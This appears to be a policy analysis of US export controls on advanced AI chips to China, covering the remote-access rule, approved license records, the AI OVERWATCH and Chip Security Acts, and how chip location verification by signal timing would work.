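Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced Nvidia chips have been able to rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. For example, a Malaysian company could lawfully buy several thousand chips and install them in Malaysia. A developer in Beijing could then open an account, upload its code and data, train a model and download the result without the chips ever leaving the country. ECRA covers exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, and BIS had not treated renting out computing time as any of these.

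The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access. It would not ban any rental by itself, because BIS would still have to write a rule specifying which customers, chips and uses need a license.

In November 2026 BIS wrote such a rule without waiting for the act, by regulating the chips instead of their rental. A company now needs a license to ship or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises companies on export controls. The rule also applies when a data center changes how it uses chips it already has. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days from November 19 to get a license.

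"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H200s at about 15,800 units each. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which score the same as H200s, so that job used almost three times the limit. A developer could not easily split such a job among several data centers, because chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, and the rule counts linked data centers as one. But separate sites can each run a finished model and answer users on their own, so a Chinese company could probably rent a good deal of computing power for this in small pieces.

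The rule weakens the case for the Remote Access Security Act, but the hawks can still give two reasons to pass it. BIS can withdraw its own rule, and the rule may be open to challenge, since Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rental arrangements contestable. A data center owner could argue that renting out a chip it has owned for years is neither an export nor a transfer. That argument would be much harder to make if the statute covered remote access.

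Hawks also have some reason to doubt that BIS would have acted on its own. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation.

The remote-access language in the NDAA deal would mainly protect the November rule against lawsuits if it merely authorizes BIS to control rentals. If it requires BIS to do so, a future administration would have to go back to Congress to drop the policy.

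### What the license records show

The hawks' third complaint is about sales the government approved. ECRA normally keeps license applications confidential, but it lets the committee release them when secrecy would harm the national interest. On November 19, 2026, Mast used this power to publish Nvidia's and AMD's license applications for China. He called it the most detailed disclosure in the law's history.

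The records list the intended buyers of the roughly 879,000 chips that BIS approved, out of 3.4 million requested. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), ByteDance and Tencent could each receive 150,000 through subsidiaries, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. Alibaba could receive 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies and together account for about 31 percent of the approved chips.

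Chris McGuire said this share raises doubts about whether the Commerce Department did any serious security review. He has a point, but some of the buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon read the same records differently, saying that BIS approved about one chip in four and did not appear to be approving everything.

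Every one of the applications rated the risk of diversion as "low". Nvidia also named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times found empty offices at both and links to companies under US sanctions. Neither company has answered the allegation, and Mast said "if" BIS approved sales to them, leaving open whether it had.

The tables, dated May 11, 2026, list the approved chips as not yet shipped. BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler told the committee in July that "very few" had shipped, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s.

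Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from sales of H200s and related chips in China in its most recent quarter, according to Inquisitr. If all of it came from H200s at about $27,000 each, a price reported in late 2025, that would be about 90,000 chips, a rough upper limit for the quarter and a tenth of what BIS had approved. For the hawks, the approvals matter even without deliveries. The Chinese government was discouraging purchases, but if it changed its mind, Chinese companies could have received several hundred thousand chips without further US approval.

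The January rule caps a product's shipments to China at half of what the company ships to US customers, and it requires an independent American laboratory to test samples before export (Federal Register, 2026). The laboratory checks only how powerful the chips are. To assess where they will end up, BIS relies largely on what the applicant reports about the buyer's security and remote users.

### Which chips the AI OVERWATCH Act covers

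Mast's original text of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would require a license for every sale of a covered chip to a company from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, even if the company operates elsewhere. It covers chips that BIS already classifies as advanced and any other data-center chip that meets one of four technical tests.

Three of the tests use total processing performance. BIS calculates it by multiplying the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is working on. It includes the length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the area of the silicon in square millimeters. It stops a company from splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones that each stay under the limit.

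The H20 does about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Dividing that by its silicon area, about 814 square millimeters, gives a performance density of 2.9. The H200 has the same area but does about 989 trillion operations per second, so its total processing performance is 15,824 and its performance density is 19.4.

| Test (a chip needs to meet only one) | H20 | H200 |
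|---|---|---|
| Processing performance of at least 4,800 | No (2,368) | Yes (15,824) |
| Performance of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6 | No (2,368 and 2.9) | Yes (15,824 and 19.4) |
| Performance of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2 | No (2,368 and 2.9) | Yes (15,824 and 19.4) |
| Memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second* | Yes (4,000) | Yes (4,800) |

*A chip can also meet this test through the speed of its connections to other chips, or through the two speeds combined.

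The H20 misses the second test by only 32 points, but the act covers it anyway because of its memory. A chip running a model for users spends much of its time waiting for data, so the H20's fast memory makes it good at this work despite its weak processor. BIS used the same reasoning when it imposed a license requirement on the H20 in April 2025.

The Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Jim Banks introduced in April with Warren and four other senators, would add a category of "restricted" chips that BIS could not license for China. The main threshold is a processing performance of 21,000. Nvidia's H200 falls below it, while its B200, a Blackwell chip, exceeds it at about 36,000.

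Chipmakers could easily design around a single threshold. In August 2025 Trump said he might allow a Blackwell chip with 30 to 50 percent less performance, and a B200 with half its performance would score 18,000. The Senate text addresses this by also banning chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, if they meet any of the three processing tests. A new chip with weak processing but strong memory, like the H20, would go through the review instead of being banned.

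The ban in the Senate text has no end date. But 24 months after the administration sends Congress an AI strategy, BIS could change the definition of a restricted chip if a majority of the agencies that review export policy agreed. This may be the source of the two-year minimum that Meeks mentioned in January. According to Faisal, the NDAA deal would shorten that minimum to 18 months.

Both bills would also cancel existing licenses for covered chips and halt new ones until two weeks after the administration submits its strategy. If the NDAA keeps those clauses, the H200 approvals that Mast published would lapse. The administration would largely control how long the halt lasts, since it could submit the strategy quickly.

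In return, BIS could designate an American cloud company a "trusted United States person", allowing it to send covered chips to most other countries without a license as long as it kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, a company would have to meet security standards, keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, limit ownership from countries of concern to 10 percent and complete annual audits or attestations. Microsoft or Amazon could then build data centers in Malaysia more easily than a local company like Megaspeed.

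### The 30-day review

BIS would have to send a license application to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking Committees at least 30 days before approving it. It would also have to certify that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to Americans or shrink the US lead in total computing power.

The hardest certification BIS would have to make is that enforceable safeguards exist to ensure the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities, even indirectly. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state's security agencies, so it is hard to see how an official could honestly certify this for Tencent or Alibaba. A strict reading of the clause would block most H200 sales without a vote in Congress. But an administration that wanted to allow the sales could probably certify them anyway, because BIS would be judging its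 own certifications and ECRA shields most of the bureau's decisions from ordinary court review.

Under Mast's original text, Congress could block a sale by passing a joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, and an override would take two thirds of both chambers. A president whose administration had just approved the license would presumably veto it.

Mast took arms sales as his model, but Congress has never blocked one with a joint resolution. Congress could stop a sale without the president's signature until the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such vetoes were unconstitutional. It has since relied on joint resolutions, which the president can veto. It came closest to blocking a sale in 1986, when the Senate fell one vote short of overriding Ronald Reagan's veto on missiles for Saudi Arabia. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the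 United Arab Emirates, and none of the override votes got near two thirds.

The chip review would be weaker than the review of arms sales in one respect. Congress can pass a law stopping an arms sale at any time before delivery, but Mast's original text gave it only 30 days to enact a resolution against a chip export. The president may take ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill, which leaves little time for both chambers to pass a resolution and then override a veto. Banks's Senate version has the 30-day wait but no special procedure for a resolution, so the Senate's leaders could decline to schedule a vote.

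Advance notice may still give Congress some influence. Before the 1986 vote, Reagan removed Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the Saudi package to win over senators. Later administrations have delayed or changed arms sales when senior members of Congress objected. The committee published the H200 approvals six months after the date on the tables. With 30 days' notice, members could have raised Maginfra and New Matrix while BIS was still deciding.

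### The president's authority

In January, David Sacks endorsed the complaint that the act would tie the president's hands, and there is a serious argument for it. Chips are a bargaining tool with Beijing, which can restrict exports of rare earths and other materials that American industry needs. A president who cannot offer chips, or who has to wait a month while Congress discusses the offer in public, has less leverage. Export policy also depends on intelligence and fast-changing technology, which the executive branch is better placed to follow than Congress.

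The hawks reply that the power over chip exports originally belonged to Congress. The Constitution gives Congress authority over foreign commerce, and presidents control these exports only because laws such as ECRA let them. Many hawks also reject offering advanced chips in negotiations, since China would keep the computing power if a deal later failed.

The hawks are clearly right on the legal question. The practical objection is stronger, but mostly against the Blackwell ban and the temporary halt on licenses, which a president could not waive. The review would limit a president's power very little, because a president could veto a resolution blocking a sale.

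## The AI safety case for verifying where chips are

China hawks support the Chip Security Act because it could expose smugglers. Many AI safety researchers support it too, but they hope to use the same technology for more than export controls. They worry that a company or government will build an AI system that nobody can control, or one that helps terrorists make weapons. Preventing that may take rules that several countries follow, and a government is unlikely to limit its own AI developers unless it can check that its rivals are limiting theirs. Chips are probably the easiest part of AI development to check.

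### Why safety researchers want to track chips

Anyone with access to a trained AI model can copy it like any other file, and ideas for better models spread whenever researchers publish or change jobs. Chips are much harder to copy or hide. In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this makes chips a good target for regulation. Training the most capable models takes thousands of chips, in buildings that draw a lot of electricity. Officials can count the chips, and sellers can refuse to supply them. Very few companies can make them, so a regulator could build a fairly complete register of new chips from those companies' records.

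If the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size without safety tests, each would want to know how many chips the other had and where they were. Inspectors could then visit every data center big enough to train such a model. Chips missing from the count would be a serious problem. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers have brought China roughly 300 times the computing power that DeepSeek used to train V3.

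The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works on AI risks, has done much of the research on location verification, or checking that an exported chip is in or near the place it is supposed to be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar 2026), written for IAPS, describes export controls as a chance to test methods that could later support international agreements. CNAS and RAND, another think tank, published early proposals for security features in chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group led by former congressman Brad Carson, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund have campaigned in Washington for chip legislation.

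The hawks care most about how much computing power China has. Feith (2026) told senators that China has less computing power than the United States and its allies, and that it is of lower quality. Hawks want to keep it that way. Many safety researchers also want an American lead, because it could give US developers time to work on safety. But for an international agreement, whether outsiders can account for China's chips matters more than how many it has. Such an agreement might even let China buy more chips in return for inspections, which most hawks would hate.

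### Doubts about controlling chips

Some people who study AI risk doubt that export controls make anyone safer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in 2025 that the story of a US-China race to superintelligence is dangerous because it makes cooperation on safety harder. Controls meant to hold China back fit that story. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued the same year that limits on the spread of powerful AI, including export controls, are infeasible to enforce and leave society relying on a single line of defense. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers are learning to do more with fewer chips, so chip controls become less effective over time.

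These are better arguments against denying chips to China than against knowing where chips are. But the two policies are hard to separate. If American controls push China to make its own chips, China will have more hardware that no American company can equip for verification. An agreement covering Huawei's chips would need China's consent, and years of export controls may make China less willing to give it.

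### Timing a reply from Singapore

Most current proposals rely on timing a message between a chip and a trusted server, often called a landmark:

1. The server, whose location the regulator knows, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer stored inside it, and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.

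The key identifies the chip, and the random number proves that the chip did not compute its response in advance. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the round trip takes *t* seconds and light travels *c* kilometers per second, the chip is at most *c* × *t* / 2 kilometers away.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the reply takes 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so the signal covered at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, and the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Light is about a third slower in the optical fiber that carries most internet traffic, which makes the practical limit about 1,000 kilometers. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in mainland China, though it could be in Malaysia.

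A reply that takes 40 milliseconds means the chip is within 6,000 kilometers of the server if the signal travels at light speed, or about 4,000 if it travels through fiber. That area includes Shenzhen and Shanghai, but the chip could also be in the same building as the server, on a congested network. Congestion, an indirect route or a busy processor can slow a reply down, but nothing can make it arrive faster than light allows, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near even though a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away. In this example, a reply within about 13 milliseconds would rule out mainland China even if the signal traveled at light speed.

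Several servers can narrow down the location, since the chip must lie where their circles overlap. An unsigned technical outline, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, also proposes calibrating the system by having the servers time messages to one another over known distances, then using the results to convert a chip's delays into likely distances. Each server would typically measure the chip's delay 20 times and keep the fastest result. This gives a much smaller area than the light-speed limit alone, but the chip is only probably inside it, because the estimate assumes that the network behaves as it did during calibration. The outline therefore recommends repeating the check over hours or days before flagging a chip.

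### Accuracy, tests and cost

The outline cites a 2022 experiment that located computers in Europe to within 100 kilometers using 80 servers, and a 2024 experiment that was similarly precise in the United States using 450. Both used ordinary computers in regions with dense networks. Accuracy could be worse in countries where internet providers route domestic traffic through other countries. An error of 100 kilometers hardly matters for telling Singapore from China, but it matters a great deal for Taiwan, which is about 130 kilometers from the mainland at the strait's narrowest point.

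There is less evidence from AI chips themselves. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, mentions a demonstration on Nvidia H100s. Two people told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. That suggests tracking works across many data centers, but smugglers, unlike Alphabet, would have a reason to cheat the system.

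In 2024 IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged that a software-only system looked feasible and relatively cheap. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, is more cautious. CSET's researchers expect a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. They think location verification would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that its serious shortcomings have received too little attention. They recommend a central timing system, with physical inspections to follow up on leads. Avellar points out that timing reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip has to be running to reply.

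### Checking what chips are used for

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it, because Chinese companies can rent chips abroad. Safety researchers have a further concern, because an agreement on AI would probably restrict how developers use chips rather than where they keep them.

Hardware-enabled verification, which uses features in a chip or its firmware to prove facts about it to outsiders, could in theory also show how chips are used. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later show inspectors how it had trained the model, and they would rerun parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. In 2024 RAND researchers examined chips that would need a renewable license to keep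 working. More recently, Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check compliance with an international agreement, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers.

None of this is close to routine use. Avellar looked for methods that exporters could adopt within about a year and, for checking how chips are used, suggested comparing a customer's stated plans with public records about its business. That might catch a shell company, but it would not reveal a secret training run.

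Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to track chips and stop them from starting up without a proper export license. Blocking startup would make a smuggled chip useless, but it would also give someone the power to disable a customer's data center, and the Chip Security Act does not require it.

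### How the Chip Security Act changed

The Senate bill that Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced in May 2025 would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. The part that safety researchers saw as most ambitious would have given the department a year to study further measures, including "workload verification methods" and ways to alter the functions of illegally acquired chips.

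The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July 15, dropped workload verification from the study and extended the deadline to a year. It would also have let exporters meet the requirement with periodic audits, or with certifications from an American company that kept control of the chips. It would not have required kill switches, which disable chips remotely, or geofencing, which stops them from working outside an approved area. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), which Bill Huizenga prepared for that year's NDAA, kept these changes.

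The substitute that the committee approved in March 2026 replaced the requirement to verify a chip's location with a requirement for a mechanism that can reliably verify whether the chip "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Huizenga's June 2026 amendment kept that aim but required an assessment first. Commerce would have 210 days to recommend mechanisms and a year to issue a final rule, which would have to follow the recommendations.

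| Version | Deadline for a requirement | What a mechanism must verify | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, May 2025 | 180 days | The chip's location | Methods must be feasible when the bill becomes law |
| House draft, July 2025 | One year | The chip's location | Audits and company certifications count |
| Committee substitute, March 2026 | One year | Whether the chip has gone to a forbidden destination | Only "to the maximum extent practicable" |
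| NDAA amendment, June 2026 | One year, after a report at 210 days | Whether the chip has gone to a forbidden destination | Only as far as Commerce's own report recommends |

The bill's supporters accepted a slower timeline and gave up a guarantee that chips would get stronger location verification. Under the later texts, Commerce could choose to require only audits, which it can already make a condition of a license. Rehman, who writes as an amateur with no legal training, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones. A company with time to prepare can hide the evidence, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did.

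The slower approach also has advantages. CSET recommends letting companies test different methods before BIS imposes one, which is roughly what the June amendment would allow. BIS could set stricter rules for countries with more smuggling, and violations would carry ECRA's penalties. Earlier versions of the bill required license holders to report credible evidence of diversion if they learned of it. Under the amendment, BIS could require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. That would be a much stronger rule, because a missing chip would be enough to trigger it, but BIS would not have to adopt it.

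News accounts of the December NDAA deal do not give the act's exact wording. In November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) described a draft that still let inspections or company attestations replace location signals. If the final text does the same, BIS will largely decide how much the law achieves.

### Backdoors, tampering and trust

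The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

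Nvidia publicly objected on security grounds. In August 2025 its security chief, David Reber, warned against building backdoors into chips and cited the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993. It encrypted phone calls but let government agencies decrypt them with stored keys. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access, and the project soon collapsed.

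The comparison fits kill switches better than location checks. A timing check needs only a signature and a clock, so it can work without letting anyone read a customer's data or turn off a chip. But it does require software that communicates with outside servers. That software could have flaws, and the operator of the checks would know where valuable data centers are. The early bills required a study of any new vulnerabilities.

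The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds to Nvidia that the act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. That claim is too strong, at least for kill switches. Under the House texts, nothing in the act directs Commerce to require one, but that is not a ban, and the June amendment leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. Congress could settle the matter by prohibiting all such features outright.

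Chinese regulators share the suspicion. When they summoned Nvidia over the H20, they cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A tracking law could give Beijing another reason to reject American chips and could put off buyers elsewhere, which adds to Nvidia's worry about losing sales to Huawei. But the Chinese government was already discouraging purchases, so the law would probably reduce sales in China only slightly.

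Location verification would also do little about the H200s that BIS has licensed for China. A chip that BIS approved for Alibaba is supposed to be in China, and a check accurate to 100 kilometers cannot show whether it has moved to a military laboratory in the same city.

Tampering is a more general weakness. A check is only as trustworthy as the chip's key and the software around it, and a government with physical control of a chip has the time and money to attack both. Supporters reply that imperfect verification can still help. Someone who has to defeat it on thousands of chips faces higher costs and a greater risk of getting caught, and investigators can start with any chip that stops replying.

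It is harder to verify the location of chips already sold. The June amendment would apply when a company exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it would miss most chips that smugglers have already moved. Software updates could add location checks to older chips, but only if the owners install them. The problem should shrink as those chips wear out and newer models replace them, though that will take years.

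### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own monitoring software in December 2025, as an optional service for data center operators. A small program called an agent runs on each server and sends information to Nvidia's cloud, including power use, temperature, errors and how busy the chips are. According to TechSpot, operators manage the agent themselves and can see where their chips are. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, also checks cryptographically that a chip is genuine and unaltered. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses communication delays to assess location, the same principle safety researchers had proposed.

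At first, Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether its Fleet Intelligence software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America. On November 30, 2026, the day before Huang's House interview, Nvidia presented the software as an anti-smuggling tool and said it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use it. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Their customers include Chinese developers, and Megaspeed has a similar business. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about 3 percent of the number Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell to China alone.

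The announcement makes it harder for the industry to call location verification infeasible. It may also create demand for verification, since some buyers see it as a way to get chips sooner. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with customers in Malaysia, said the company would adopt the software if that helped win approval for shipments (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

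But the requirement is a company policy, which Nvidia can change, and it does not cover businesses that buy chips for their own use. Customers also run the agent themselves, so a dishonest customer could switch it off. Enforcement would then depend largely on how Nvidia responds when chips stop reporting, and Nvidia could lose a large customer if it acts. To avoid this conflict of interest, CSET recommends that an independent organization certified by BIS run the verification servers.
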